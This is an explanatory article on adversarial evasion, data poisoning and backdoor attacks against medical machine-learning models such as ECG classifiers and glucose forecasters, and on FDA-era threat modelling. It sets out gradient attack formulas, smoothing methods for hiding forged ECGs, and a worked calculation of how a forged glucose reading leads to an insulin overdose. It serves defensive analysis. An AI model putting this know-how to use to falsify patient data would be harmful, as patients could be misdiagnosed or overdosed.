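Take a 30-second ECG as a list of voltages, x. The model f turns x into a diagnosis, and y is the correct one. The loss, L(f(x), y), is a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. During training, engineers adjust the model to make the loss small. An attacker leaves the model alone and looks for a list of changes, d, that makes the loss large:

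maximise L(f(x + d), y), with no value in d larger than e in either direction

The limit e keeps the change d small enough to escape notice. In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) set e at 20 mg/dL for some of their attacks on a glucose model. An attacker who wants a specific wrong answer t, such as "normal" for a patient with atrial fibrillation, minimises L(f(x + d), t) instead.

The quickest way to find d is the fast gradient sign method. The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, shows for each point in the recording whether raising the voltage there would make the answer more wrong or less wrong. The attacker moves every point by the full e in the harmful direction:

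d = e · sign(∇L(f(x), y))

Projected gradient descent does the same in many smaller steps. After each step, it recomputes the gradient and moves any point that has shifted by more than e back to that limit. It takes longer but usually finds a better d.

Tiny changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose the model's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. If an attacker moves every input by e in the worst direction, the score shifts by e(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|). Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so if the weights are similar in size, the attack moves the score about √n times as far as noise does. A 30-second ECG at 300 samples a second has 9,000 points, which makes the factor about 95. An hour of glucose readings has 12 points, which makes it about 3.5.

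Neural networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but the comparison helps explain why researchers can hide an attack in an ECG but have to make much more visible changes to a glucose trace. It also suggests that a simple model is not necessarily safe. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* notes that linear models and other machine-learning methods are vulnerable too.

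### What the body allows

Researchers first developed these methods on photographs, where a slight change in each pixel is hard to see. But an ECG is a line, and people notice when it becomes jagged. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019) found that the standard method left small square steps in the trace that no heart would produce.

They solved this by building the smoothness into d. The attacker chooses a rough list of changes θ, and the software blurs it with several bell-shaped curves K of different widths and takes the average:

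d = (θ∗K₁ + θ∗K₂ + … + θ∗Kₘ) / m

Here ∗ replaces each point with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The attacker then optimises θ, so every candidate is smooth before it reaches the model.

In *ECGadv*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019) penalised the roughness of the change, d, instead of its size. They measured roughness as the variance of the differences between successive values of d. A change that rises or falls steadily scores zero, and a jagged one scores high. Online volunteers judged the smooth versions closer to the original than versions made with the usual measure of size in 81 per cent of cases.

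The change d must meet other restrictions besides smoothness. ECG devices filter out slow drift and mains hum, so they remove any part of d at those frequencies before it reaches the model. A change that is too tall can make the software count heartbeats that never happened. The altered values must also be possible in a living patient.

To be believable, falsified signals must also agree with each other. A heart rate that doubles while blood pressure and breathing stay exactly the same looks odd. In a hospital ECG, the relationship between signals can be exact, because the voltage in lead II equals the sum of the voltages in leads I and III. An attacker who alters each lead separately will break that equation unless the attack's optimisation includes it, and a simple check would then expose the forgery.

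An attacker can avoid most of this work by replacing the patient's ECG with one from somebody who has the desired diagnosis, which requires no knowledge of the model. Chen and colleagues argue that a system could catch this swap by comparing the recording with the patient's earlier ones, since an ECG is nearly as individual as a fingerprint. This check only works if the system keeps earlier recordings, and it would miss a replay of the patient's own ECG from a healthier day.

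Optimising falsified data is worth an attacker's effort mainly when a person or program will compare the data with something else, or when the attacker can only add a weak signal to a real one.

### ECG classifiers

An attack that Han and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2020 made the problem widely known. They attacked a 13-layer neural network that had won a 2017 competition for detecting abnormal heart rhythms. The competition supplied 8,528 recordings from single-lead ECGs, the type that a smartwatch takes. The team trained the network on 90 per cent of them and attacked the rest. This was a white-box attack, meaning that they had full access to the model, including its gradients.

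Before the attack, the model was right about 88 per cent of the time. The attack changed its diagnosis for 74 per cent of the recordings it had classified correctly. Two medical specialists compared 250 recordings with their altered versions and judged, on average, that 246.5 of the pairs showed the same diagnosis. When asked to pick out the altered trace, they were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were right 95 per cent of the time when the traces had been altered with the older, jagged method.

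The team also added small random changes to one of the altered recordings 1,000 times, and the model got all 1,000 versions wrong, so the altered recordings were not rare accidents. This matters because an attack that fails at the slightest disturbance would be useless outside a computer.

Even so, the researchers accepted that a hacker would struggle to repeat the attack on data from a real device, according to Medical Xpress's *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020).

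Chen and colleagues attacked a different network on the same data, choosing the wrong label in advance. For each of 1,300 recordings, they tried to make the network give each of the three incorrect labels, and their smoothness method succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time. Three cardiologists gave every altered recording they saw the same diagnosis as its original. They noticed some of the changes but attributed them to instrument noise.

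In a harder test, the team computed one change from one patient's recording, passed it through typical ECG filters, shifted it in time at random and added it to other patients' recordings. The change still worked between 97 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of labels. The forged signal lasted the full 30 seconds in that test, and the success rate fell a lot for most pairs when the signal was shorter. The team also lacked the equipment to inject the signal into a real device, so they ran the whole test in software.

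Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, tested such an attack on hardware. They targeted a network that labels each heartbeat separately, with an accuracy of 93.4 per cent. They computed short waveforms meant to make the network label any heartbeat as premature, wherever in the beat the waveform lands, by optimising each one over many heartbeats and many random positions at once. In software, the waveform for premature beats from the heart's upper chambers worked 65.4 per cent of the time, and the one for the lower chambers 56.2 per cent.

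They then attached electrodes to the chest of a healthy volunteer. A computer recorded the heartbeat for five seconds, scaled the forged waveform to match, and mixed it into the signal through a wire. The team ran ten two-minute trials with each waveform, with 40 injections per trial. On average, the injections added about five false beats of the first type per trial and three of the second, a success rate of roughly 8 to 13 per cent.

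Even that small gain should be interpreted with some caution. The classifier mislabelled about 7.8 per cent of the volunteer's heartbeats when nobody was attacking it, so five extra errors in two minutes do not stand out much from its usual ones. The waveform was also visible enough to make an ECG specialist suspicious. The conditions favoured the attackers, who knew the model completely and had a wire into the equipment. The radio attacks on heart devices in *Ghost Talk* had neither advantage.

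The gap between 65 and 13 per cent is the best available estimate of how much less effective the attack is under real conditions. It comes from one volunteer and a homemade circuit, and a more careful engineer might well narrow it. Ono and colleagues attribute the gap to electrical noise and their rough method of matching the length of the forged waveform to each heartbeat.

Later work no longer tries to make the changes invisible. In *SCAR*, Jia and Liao (2025) argue that a forgery should look like a disease, because doctors dismiss faint jitter as a technical fault. They computed a single change to add to every patient's ECG. It had to stay below 0.1 or 0.2 millivolts, depending on the lead, contain no frequencies above 15 hertz, and vary smoothly over about 50 milliseconds. It fooled the network they had used to design it on 82 per cent of recordings. In 90 per cent of the successful cases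 the network reported a heart attack, although the researchers had not targeted a particular diagnosis. The change had raised the part of the trace that rises in many real heart attacks.

It is odd to call this result an evasion attack, because if the altered ECG really looks like a heart attack, the model has classified it correctly and the error is in the data. Jia and Liao say that cardiologists found the changes medically plausible, but they give no figures to support this. Their three limits also omit the equation that relates the leads.

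The older attack still works on newer networks. In *CPR*, Jia and Liao (2025) used Han and colleagues' smooth method to attack a standard network on a large public collection of hospital ECGs. The network's F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.80 to 0.53.

### Glucose predictors

A glucose model forecasts a number instead of choosing a label, so an attacker tries to push the forecast past a threshold. The danger is a falsely high forecast, which can lead to insulin that the patient does not need.

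Elnawawy and colleagues tested this in 2024 on data from six people with type 1 diabetes who had worn sensors for eight weeks. They targeted a published neural network that forecasts glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead, with a typical error of about 18 mg/dL at 30 minutes. The attacker could change only the continuous glucose monitor (CGM) readings but could see everything else in the app, such as meals and insulin doses.

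A search program called URET tried different false readings and kept the ones that raised the forecast. The researchers required every forged value to exceed their threshold for high glucose, which was 125 mg/dL for a fasting patient and 180 mg/dL after a meal. They capped forged values at 499 mg/dL, the highest in the data. The table shows how often the model then forecast high glucose for each patient, listed from most resistant to least.

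| True glucose | Fasting | After a meal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 67.4–100% | 44.2–97.9% |
| Low | 72.4–100% | 28.0–100% |

These numbers look alarming largely because of the set-up. Every forged reading was already in the high range, so a forecast of high glucose was often sensible. A rule that repeated the latest reading would fail every time the attacker forged that reading. Compared with that rule, the neural network performed rather well for some patients, probably because it also used earlier readings, meals and insulin.

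The experiment is therefore better evidence of the danger of access to sensor data than of a weakness in machine learning. Anyone who can alter the sensor data can mislead almost any program that relies on it, including the model-predictive controllers in today's insulin pumps, which have no trained components. The search can help an attacker by finding a smaller or shorter falsification that still works.

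In *Learning from the Good Ones*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025) added the other six people in the same public dataset and again found wide differences between patients. They placed three of the twelve in a less vulnerable group, and two of them had the highest ratios of normal to abnormal readings. Perhaps a sudden high reading carries less weight in a model for someone whose glucose is usually steady, but with only twelve people this is a guess. The 2024 study had suggested a different reason, that some patients' richer histories produce better models.

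All of these rates measure wrong forecasts. In the researchers' hypothetical system, an app turns the forecast into a recommended dose, which the patient must approve before the pump delivers it. A patient who feels shaky from low glucose might refuse the dose, but one who is asleep or trusts the app might not.

### Hospital vital signs and the pulse

*ROAST* extends the method to intensive care. It targets a published model that predicts death from hospital records and another that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from hourly vital signs and laboratory results. The attacker changed one measurement in each, a pacemaker rate in the death model and the heart rate in the sepsis model.

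The forged heart rates, between 120 and 140 beats a minute, are plausible in intensive care. The forged pacemaker rates are less plausible because Elnawawy and colleagues set them between 150 and 200, while the highest in the dataset was 130. A basic range check would stop that attack before the data reached the model.

The researchers placed 12,111 of 13,000 patients in the mortality data, and 29,037 of 40,336 in the sepsis data, in the group they labelled more vulnerable. Their score squares the difference between the forged and true measurement and multiplies it by a weight for how strongly that measurement is linked to the outcome. These figures are not success rates, because the score does not count how many predictions changed from safe to unsafe.

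The target sepsis model scored 0.278 in a competition where a perfect model would score 1, so it makes many mistakes even with unaltered data. Staff who are used to false alerts from such a model may not notice a few more, and may not notice when an alert is missing.

*Digital and Physical-World Attacks on Remote Pulse Detection* (2021) describes an attack on software that measures heart rate from a video of the face. The software uses a neural network to turn slight changes in skin colour, caused by blood flow, into a pulse wave. Using videos of 11 people, the researchers altered the images so that the network's output moved towards a smooth wave at a heart rate they had chosen. They also describe a physical attack that does not require altering the video file.

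That experiment is relevant to camera-based monitors such as Oxehealth's, although it did not use one. It is less relevant to smartwatches, whose light sensors sit against the skin, so an outsider cannot easily shine light at them. There appears to be little evidence on attacks against the pulse and motion models in watches. The single-lead ECG experiments are closer to what a watch does, but an attacker would still have to get the altered signal into the watch or the phone.

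### Poisoned data, hidden triggers and altered models

Data poisoning corrupts a model during training, whereas evasion leaves the model unchanged. The attacker adds falsified data to the genuine training data, and training produces the model that best fits the combination. The attacker chooses the false data so that this model makes as many mistakes as possible on real patients, or makes one particular mistake. The simplest method is to use wrong labels. A network trained on enough ECGs of atrial fibrillation labeled "normal" will learn to miss the condition.

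Poisoning takes more work than evasion, because the attacker has to corrupt many records and wait for the next round of training. But it can also do more harm, since one poisoned model can affect every patient who uses it. Elnawawy and colleagues found that most of the devices vulnerable to poisoning rely on equipment that many patients share.

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a more selective form of poisoning. The attacker adds a small pattern to some training recordings and labels them all "normal". The trained model performs well on ordinary patients but returns "normal" whenever the pattern appears. Ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal this, because the test recordings do not contain the pattern. Ono and colleagues suggest a hardware equivalent in which a dishonest manufacturer hides their signal generator inside an ECG device and switches it on over the network.

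An attacker who can write to the device may not need any of this, because a trained model is a file of numbers, and changing the numbers changes its behaviour. Mitra and colleagues list compromised configuration files as a way to do this. Existing types of break-in are enough. The flaws in B. Braun's pump and the Contec monitor let attackers change stored settings or programs, and a model file on a similar device would have been just as exposed.

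Model theft makes evasion easier, though it harms no one directly. An attacker can send the model many inputs, record the outputs and train a copy to reproduce them. If the model runs on a phone, the attacker may be able to take the file itself. With a copy, the attacker can compute gradients and try thousands of forgeries without alerting the manufacturer. Mitra and colleagues point out that the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 includes theft among the risks to medical AI.

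These routes are well established in general machine-learning research. For pumps, monitors and wearables, they are still mostly hypothetical, and there is much less experimental evidence for them than for evasion.

### Would it work on a real product?

Han, Chen, Ono and their colleagues all had access to the target model, which a criminal normally would not, and this is the most common objection to their work. Given this limitation, Ono and colleagues concluded that the most likely attacker is a dishonest hospital employee, who can reach the equipment and might have inside knowledge of the model. They suggest money as the motive, such as fees for unnecessary treatment.

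The glucose studies are weaker evidence on this point than they appear. Elnawawy and colleagues describe the 2024 attack as black-box, meaning the attacker does not know the model's structure or training data. But URET ranks its candidate forgeries by the model's loss, so it must be able to run the model repeatedly. An attacker who has only broken into the Bluetooth link between a sensor and a phone cannot do that.

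An attacker who has no access to a device's model may be able to build a substitute. Public ECG collections are free to download, and so are good models trained on them. An attack computed on one network often works on another, because networks trained for the same task tend to rely on similar features.

In *SCAR*, Jia and Liao's forgery worked on 82 per cent of recordings with the network they had used to compute it, 58 per cent with a second type of network and 31 per cent with a third. With networks for two other ECG collections, it worked on 29 and 35 per cent. When they computed the forgery from a collection of noisy recordings instead, it worked on only 8 per cent with the network for one of the other collections.

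An attacker can therefore use a substitute model, but a poor one is not much use, and the attacker may not know how good it is until the attack fails. These figures also come from software. Ono and colleagues' success rate fell by about four fifths or more when they moved to hardware, even though they had full knowledge of the model. An attacker who had to use a substitute and work through hardware would presumably do worse than either set of results suggests. That would still be enough for someone who can try all day and needs to succeed only once, but not enough to control a diagnosis reliably.

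The experiments may also have used models unlike those in the actual products. To connect published attacks with products, Elnawawy and colleagues looked up or guessed the type of algorithm each product uses, then searched for an attack on that type. The matches can be loose. For WellDoc BlueStar, a diabetes app that works with numbers, they cite an attack on a model that recognises diabetic eye disease in images. They also listed d-Nav as a neural network, although its manufacturer describes fixed dosing rules. The 2024 paper says that finding such an attack does not prove the product is vulnerable.

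Mitra and colleagues judged that 11 of 15 authorised devices were susceptible to false data injection. They did this by comparing documents against known weaknesses, not by attacking the devices, so the same caution applies to their count.

Their argument about access is harder to dismiss. When a system combines several companies' products, an attacker can choose the weakest. Mitra and colleagues cite a survey of 966 medical products from 117 vendors that found 993 vulnerabilities, 160 of them with publicly available attack code. Although most were in hospital software and many would not let anyone alter a measurement, the maker of a diabetes app still cannot fix a flaw in another company's sensor.

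The risk from falsified data depends on the signal. An attacker needs access, a good copy of the model and some luck with the electronics to change an ECG diagnosis without a cardiologist noticing. But access to the readings may be enough to make a glucose program recommend too much insulin.

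## How do engineers trace an attack to patient harm before a device is sold?

Consider an illustrative patient whose glucose is steady at 100 mg/dL. An attacker changes the next sensor reading to 190 before it reaches the dosing software. The software aims for 110, and its settings assume that one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, so it calculates a dose of

(190 − 110) / 50 = 1.6 units

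With the true reading, it would have given no correction. The insulin lowers glucose by 1.6 × 50 = 80 mg/dL, so the patient's glucose heads towards 20 mg/dL. Anything under 70 is low, and 20 can cause a coma or death.

The figure of 50 cancels out, so if that setting is accurate, the result does not depend on how sensitive the patient is to insulin. Whenever the forged reading is above the target, glucose heads towards

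target − (forged reading − true reading)

which here is 110 − (190 − 100) = 20. Any forged reading above 140 would take this patient below 70. People with diabetes often reach 140 after a meal, so a check for impossible values would not catch the forgery.

Real systems have more safeguards than this. They subtract insulin that is still working from earlier doses and limit how much they give, and the patient may feel their blood sugar drop and eat something. The simplified version still shows what has to happen before anyone is hurt. The attacker must tamper with the reading, the software must accept it, the pump must deliver the dose, and nobody can notice in time to intervene.

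Engineers can trace a suppressed alarm to an injury in a similar way. Suppose a monitor is set to sound an alarm when blood oxygen falls below 90 per cent, and a patient's level falls to 80. An attacker who blocks the monitor's messages to the nurses' station silences the alarm there but not at the bedside. Lowering the alarm limit to 75 per cent silences it in both places, and the patient is harmed because no one treats the low oxygen.

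With a wearable, false data passes through more people before it causes harm. Suppose someone alters the pulse data on a phone so that a healthy person receives a warning of atrial fibrillation. The wearer sees a doctor, who orders an ECG and finds a normal rhythm. The attack has worried the wearer and perhaps left them with a bill. It would cause an injury only if the doctor skipped the ECG and prescribed a blood thinner, and the wearer then bled.

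### Asking what could go wrong

Threat modelling means working out in advance what an attacker could do to a system, by which route and under which assumptions. The *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021), from the non-profit research organisation MITRE and the medical device consortium MDIC, organises this work around four questions: what the team is building, what could go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team has done the job well enough. The FDA paid for the playbook, but it is not FDA policy.

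One of the playbook's examples is a fictional ankle monitor that estimates a patient's risk of stroke. The patient wears it at night, and it sends readings by Bluetooth to a phone. Once a day, the phone uploads them to a cloud service, where an algorithm analyses them. The team starts by drawing this route and marking each place where data passes from one party's control to another's.

At each of those places, the team can use a checklist of threats called STRIDE, which stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Some of these threats can matter much more than others. If an attacker blocks the uploads, the app tells the patient after 24 hours. If an attacker alters the readings, the patient may get no warning, and the doctor may see a falsely low risk of stroke. The doctor looks at the results after the first week and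 plans the next consultation for two months later, so the error could go unnoticed for weeks.

The team then decides whether to eliminate each threat, reduce it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. MITRE and MDIC also list data flows that deserve special attention, including software updates, programming commands, and the sending and silencing of alarms.

The FDA's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, issued in February 2026, recommends that manufacturers treat hospital networks as hostile in their threat models. They should assume that an adversary controls the network and can alter, drop and replay packets, the small units in which networks carry data. Altering a packet can change a glucose reading from 100 to 190. Dropping one can stop an alarm from reaching the nurses, and replaying one can repeat an old command, as in the attack on Medtronic's insulin pumps. Under this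 assumption, manufacturers cannot rely on the hospital's firewall to protect patients.

Some attackers do not need the network, such as partners, relatives and carers, who may know the patient's password or own the account. Straw, Polamarasetty and Jaafar (2026) argue in *Abusing the Internet of Medical Things* that threat models for medical devices usually leave these people out. They drew attack trees for a person with a connected insulin pump and hearing aids. An attack tree starts with the attacker's goal and branches into the ways of reaching it, and theirs also include the injuries that could follow.

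An abuser who repeatedly gives slightly too little insulin could, over years, cause blindness or kidney failure. Another could lower the victim's glucose while making the sensor records look normal, so that the victim doubts their own symptoms. These examples are hypothetical, but an English court has dealt with a simpler case. *Suspended sentence for woman who delivered insulin overdose to her partner* reports that a woman used the Bluetooth remote for her partner's insulin pump, after he had left the remote downstairs, to give him 24.5 units while he was in bed. He noticed the pump running, disconnected it and called an ambulance.

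That is about fifteen times the dose in the worked example. She sent the command from the right remote without hacking anything, so encryption would not have stopped her. A threat model limited to hackers would miss this attack, the only one of these known to have been used on a real patient.

### Scoring risk without a history

Manufacturers normally assess safety under ISO 14971, which combines the severity of a harm with its probability. This works well for a motor that wears out, because manufacturers can estimate future failures from past ones.

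Attackers choose when and where to act, so their behavior is hard to predict from past failures. The FDA considers it impossible to calculate the likelihood of a cybersecurity incident from historical data or modelling. It recommends instead scoring exploitability, which is how easily someone could use a flaw. Common scales rate a flaw by whether the attacker must touch the device or can work from a distance, whether the attack needs a password, and whether it depends on a mistake by the user.

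Jay Radcliffe demonstrated a radio attack on the old insulin pumps in 2011, so a score based on exploitability would have made the flaw urgent eight years before the recall. A score based on past attacks would have put the risk near zero, because no radio attacks on patients were known at the time.

The record of past attacks may also be incomplete. Straw and colleagues staged a suspicious death for police and forensic practitioners, using a dummy with a connected insulin pump as the murder weapon. Participants routinely overlooked medical devices. If investigators do not collect the pump, an attack through it is unlikely to appear in any statistics.

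Flaws in a device tend to become easier to exploit as it ages. The FDA reasons that if a hired tester can exploit a flaw before the device goes on sale, attackers will probably find it easier to exploit later. It recommends that manufacturers either assume the worst case for exploitability or justify a lower score. Manufacturers should design out any flaw that CISA lists as already being exploited.

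An exploitability score does not indicate whether anyone would want to carry out the attack. A team that assumes the worst about everything ends up with a long list of urgent problems, which it must then rank by severity of harm. People may also be tempted to adjust the inputs until the score falls below a threshold. MITRE and MDIC therefore advise using the score as one input to the safety assessment, where the team decides whether the risk is acceptable.

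### Connecting security to the safety process

The worked example fits the framework of ISO 14971, in which a hazard is a potential source of harm and a sequence of events turns it into a situation where someone can get hurt. The standard was designed mainly for accidents, so manufacturers need a way to account for deliberate attacks.

The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) publishes two documents for this purpose. *Principles for medical device security* (2016), known as TIR57, gives guidance on managing security risk within the ISO 14971 process. *Standard for medical device security* (2023), known as SW96, sets requirements for the same work. According to the American National Standards Institute, SW96 covers design, production and the period after production. Like other technical standards, it is voluntary by default.

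TIR57 recommends assessing security and safety separately, with regular exchanges between the two assessments. In the worked example, the security team finds that someone can alter readings on the way to the dosing software and scores how easy that is. It passes the finding to the safety team as a possible cause of an insulin overdose. The safety team rates the harm as potentially fatal and asks for a safeguard, which the security team designs and tests.

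The safety team then has to check the protection itself. If the pump rejects every reading that fails an authenticity check, a fault in that check could leave the patient without automatic dosing. Passwords can create a similar hazard. The lack of one is a security flaw, but Straw and colleagues note that many of the controllers patients use at home to adjust implants and other devices have none, because a password might delay life-saving care. If the safety and security teams work separately, each could approve a change that harms the patient.

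A separate security assessment also covers harms that fall largely outside ISO 14971, such as a leaked medical record. Under TIR57, the manufacturer should first try to remove any security risk through design, then add protective measures, and only then rely on instructions to the user.

Outsiders can't easily tell how many manufacturers do this work. Mitra and colleagues read the public summaries of AI devices that the FDA had authorised by April 2025. More than 65 per cent of the summaries either gave no information about a security risk assessment or described one that they considered inadequate. No summary from before 2014 mentioned such an assessment, and mentions have become more common since. Some manufacturers may have done an assessment without publishing it.

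### STPA-Sec, step by step

Many older safety methods start with a part that breaks and trace the consequences. In the worked example, no part breaks. The sensor measures correctly, the radio delivers a message, the software calculates correctly, and the pump gives the commanded dose. The patient is still in danger because the software has false information about the patient's body.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec) starts from that kind of problem. Engineers model the device, its software and the people around it as a control system, then look for commands that would be dangerous in particular circumstances. Hallajiyan and colleagues describe five steps, which are applied to two of the examples in the table.

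| Step | False glucose reading | Suppressed alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Losses to avoid | The patient is injured or dies | The patient is injured or dies |
| Hazards | The patient receives too much insulin | The patient deteriorates and nobody knows |
| Control actions | Deliver a correction dose | Sound the alarm; change its limit |
| Unsafe conditions | True glucose is already at or below the target | Oxygen is below the limit that staff chose, but no alarm sounds |
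| Constraints | Limit the dose until something else confirms the high reading | Warn staff if messages stop; let only authorised staff change the limit |

An analyst can start from a published list of hazards. *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (2025), a study of a syringe pump, includes one for a generic insulin pump. The treatment hazards on that list are overdose, underdose and incorrect treatment (the wrong drug or the wrong concentration). False readings can cause an overdose or an underdose. The list also covers dangers such as electric shock and infection, which an analyst studying false data can set aside.

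For each control action, the analyst asks what would happen if the system failed to take it, took it when it should not, took it at the wrong time, or stopped it too soon or too late. All four can be dangerous with insulin. An attacker who changes a glucose reading from 250 to 100 mg/dL can make the system withhold a dose the patient needs. Delaying the readings can make the system give a correct dose at the wrong time.

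In the last step, engineers turn the analysis into a requirement specific enough to build and test, such as a dose limit. In the worked example, the patient's glucose can fall by 30 mg/dL before reaching 70, and each unit of insulin lowers it by 50 mg/dL, so the limit on unconfirmed insulin would be 30 / 50 = 0.6 units. The limit must apply to total unconfirmed insulin rather than to each dose, because otherwise the attacker could send another false reading five minutes later and obtain another 0.6 units.

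Even this limit depends on a guess about the patient's true glucose, which the system does not know. If it were 80 instead of 100, 0.6 units would lower it to 50. A stricter limit would be safer during an attack but would slow treatment for patients whose glucose really is 190. STPA-Sec helps engineers see this tradeoff, but they still have to choose the limit themselves.

The method has also drawn criticism for being too closely tied to safety. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* argues that it leaves out problems such as confidentiality, which matter for security but may not cause an accident. Leaving out confidentiality can also affect safety, because an attacker who reads a patient's meal times can forge more convincing glucose values. There is good reason to use both methods, since a threat model that follows the data would be more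 likely to catch this problem.

### What these analyses have found

In the best-known result, Mitra and colleagues judged 11 of 15 FDA-authorised devices vulnerable to false data injection. They reached this result by matching documents against known flaws, and for seven of the devices they made a best guess at the type of model.

The other four devices may still be unsafe. They are probably the four entries in the comparison that list only a general connection, such as Bluetooth or the internet, instead of a particular flaw. One of these is the One Drop glucose system, although the same researchers found a published attack on a similar system. The figure of 11 measures how often a plausible route was easy to find in public documents.

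Tracing attacks to patient harm by hand is slow, because each device can work with many others and new flaws appear constantly. In May 2026, Hallajiyan and colleagues published SAMD, which uses language models to automate part of STPA-Sec. They tried it on five FDA-cleared devices. The insulin adviser d-Nav and the camera-based monitor Oxehealth Vital Signs are close to the devices discussed here. The other three measure bone density, look for diabetic eye disease and assess embryos.

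SAMD first had to find the technologies named in each device's documents, such as Wi-Fi or Android. It found all 30, for a reported score of 100 per cent. The score covers only what manufacturers had made public. Oxehealth's documents, for example, did not name an operating system or any firmware.

The tool then searched a public database for flaws in those technologies, taking up to ten of the most recent for each, and found 165. A language model classified 57 of them as useful for injecting false data. The researchers checked those 57 by hand and agreed with 36 (63.2 per cent). They also checked 22 of the 108 rejected flaws and agreed with every rejection.

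| Device | Flaws SAMD kept | Flaws people confirmed | Scenarios judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| d-Nav | 9 | 4 | 100% |
| Oxehealth Vital Signs | 17 | 8 | 100% |
| Bone density software | 8 | 6 | 100% |
| Eye disease software | 22 | 17 | 76.5% |
| Embryo software | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Across d-Nav and Oxehealth, people confirmed only 12 of 26 suspected flaws, and the other 14 were false alarms. An analyst can discard a false alarm in a few minutes. A missed flaw is more serious, and a search limited to the ten newest records could easily miss an old flaw that many devices still have.

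In its last step, SAMD wrote an attack scenario for each of the 36 confirmed flaws, from the attacker's first research to the effect on the patient. A scenario counted as correct only if two other language models both accepted every step. The reported score of 95.3 per cent is the average of the five device scores, so the embryo software's single scenario counts as much as the eye software's seventeen. Counting every scenario equally gives about 32 of 36, or 89 per cent.

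The judges checked whether each scenario was consistent with the device's description and the known flaw. Nobody carried out the attacks, so a high score means that the scenarios were coherent and relevant, and an engineer would still have to find out whether they work. People had checked five scenarios at an earlier stage to choose which language model should write the rest.

Mitra and colleagues used an earlier version of the tool to analyze d-Nav. They chose low blood glucose as the hazard and excess insulin as the unsafe action, and assumed that the patient's Wi-Fi router had an unpatched flaw. The tool produced a coherent nine-step scenario in which the attacker enters the home network, alters glucose readings and causes an overdose. But the tool does not account for a device's existing safety margins, such as d-Nav's limits on how far and how often a dose can rise. The scenario is therefore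 a reasonable starting point for an analyst, but on its own it greatly overstates how quickly the attack could hurt someone.

The main benefit is speed. Hallajiyan and colleagues estimate that a person would take five and a half hours to analyse the eye disease software, compared with about three minutes for SAMD. SAMD used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so a newer one might well produce fewer false alarms. The researchers still recommend that a person review the final results.

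### Who answers for someone else's sensor

In the worked example, the maker of the dosing software may have done nothing wrong, because the flaw could be in a glucose meter that the patient later bought from another company. Hallajiyan and colleagues argue that the software's maker could still be liable for failing to anticipate the risk, because its product makes the clinical decision. Their argument is a warning to manufacturers rather than settled law, since they are engineers and do not cite a court ruling.

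The FDA calls cybersecurity a responsibility shared by manufacturers, hospitals, clinicians and patients, but it recommends that a manufacturer assess its device as part of the larger system, including the other devices it connects to. In the FDA's example, a thermometer that works alone needs few protections, but one that feeds a safety-critical control loop needs many more. The company that built the loop knows it depends on a thermometer, but the thermometer's maker may not know about the loop.

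US quality rules require manufacturers to control their suppliers. That duty fits a Bluetooth chip that a company buys and builds into its pump. It fits less well when a company's software works with a meter that the patient chooses in a pharmacy, because the meter's maker is not the company's supplier and need not answer its questions.

Manufacturers have often left such equipment out of their assessments. Elnawawy and colleagues found that the makers of the eye disease software had considered several of its security risks but had not assessed the camera that supplies its images. They knew of no flaw in the camera itself, but it came with a computer running Windows 7, which had known flaws that an attacker could use to alter the images.

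A manufacturer can reduce the problem by supporting fewer sensors. Each of the seven automated insulin systems that Mitra and colleagues compared in 2025 worked with only one or two specific models of continuous glucose monitor. A company can test two models thoroughly and ask their makers about security. The maker of the Dreamed Advisor Pro, which accepts far more models, cannot realistically do the same. But when a system supports fewer sensors, patients lose the freedom to choose a cheaper or more comfortable one.

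The remaining option is to transfer the risk to users, for example by telling them which sensors to avoid or how to secure their phones. The FDA considers this appropriate only when the manufacturer knows all the relevant risks, has assessed them and has explained them to the user. It also asks manufacturers to consider whether the user, especially a patient, can take on that role. A hospital with a security team may be able to isolate a vulnerable sensor on its own network, but a patient at home usually cannot, and may have no way to tell that a reading of 190 should have been 100.

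## What must a manufacturer show the US regulator?

Since 29 March 2023, a company that wants to sell a new connected medical device in the United States has had to show the FDA how it will keep the device secure. Congress created this requirement in December 2022 by adding section 524B to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section is less than a page long and does not mention AI. Most of the detail is in FDA guidance, and the guidance that deals most directly with attacks on trained models is still a draft.

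### Which devices the law covers

Section 524B applies to "cyber devices". According to the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, a cyber device meets three conditions:

- It includes software that the company validated, installed or authorised, either as the device itself or as part of it.
- It can connect to the internet.
- It has technological features, again validated, installed or authorised by the company, that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats.

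Most cases depend on the internet condition, which the FDA interprets broadly in its February 2026 guidance. A device meets this condition if it could connect by any means, whether or not the manufacturer intended it to. Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and mobile radio all qualify, as do Ethernet, serial and USB ports, even if only technicians use them.

A hospital infusion pump with Wi-Fi meets all three conditions because it runs on firmware, receives drug libraries over the network, and has network software that could contain flaws. A bedside monitor with only a wired network port meets them too. Even if a CGM sends its readings only to the patient's phone, its Bluetooth connection is enough for the FDA. A smartwatch is harder to classify because only some of its functions are medical devices.

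A pump with no radio, port or socket would fall outside the definition of a cyber device. But researchers tripled a pump's flow with an infrared laser without using any connection, so the law can exclude a device whose sensor is easy to fool. The FDA's guidance is broader and covers any device that contains software, but a manufacturer can depart from it. Having a trained model doesn't affect whether a device is a cyber device.

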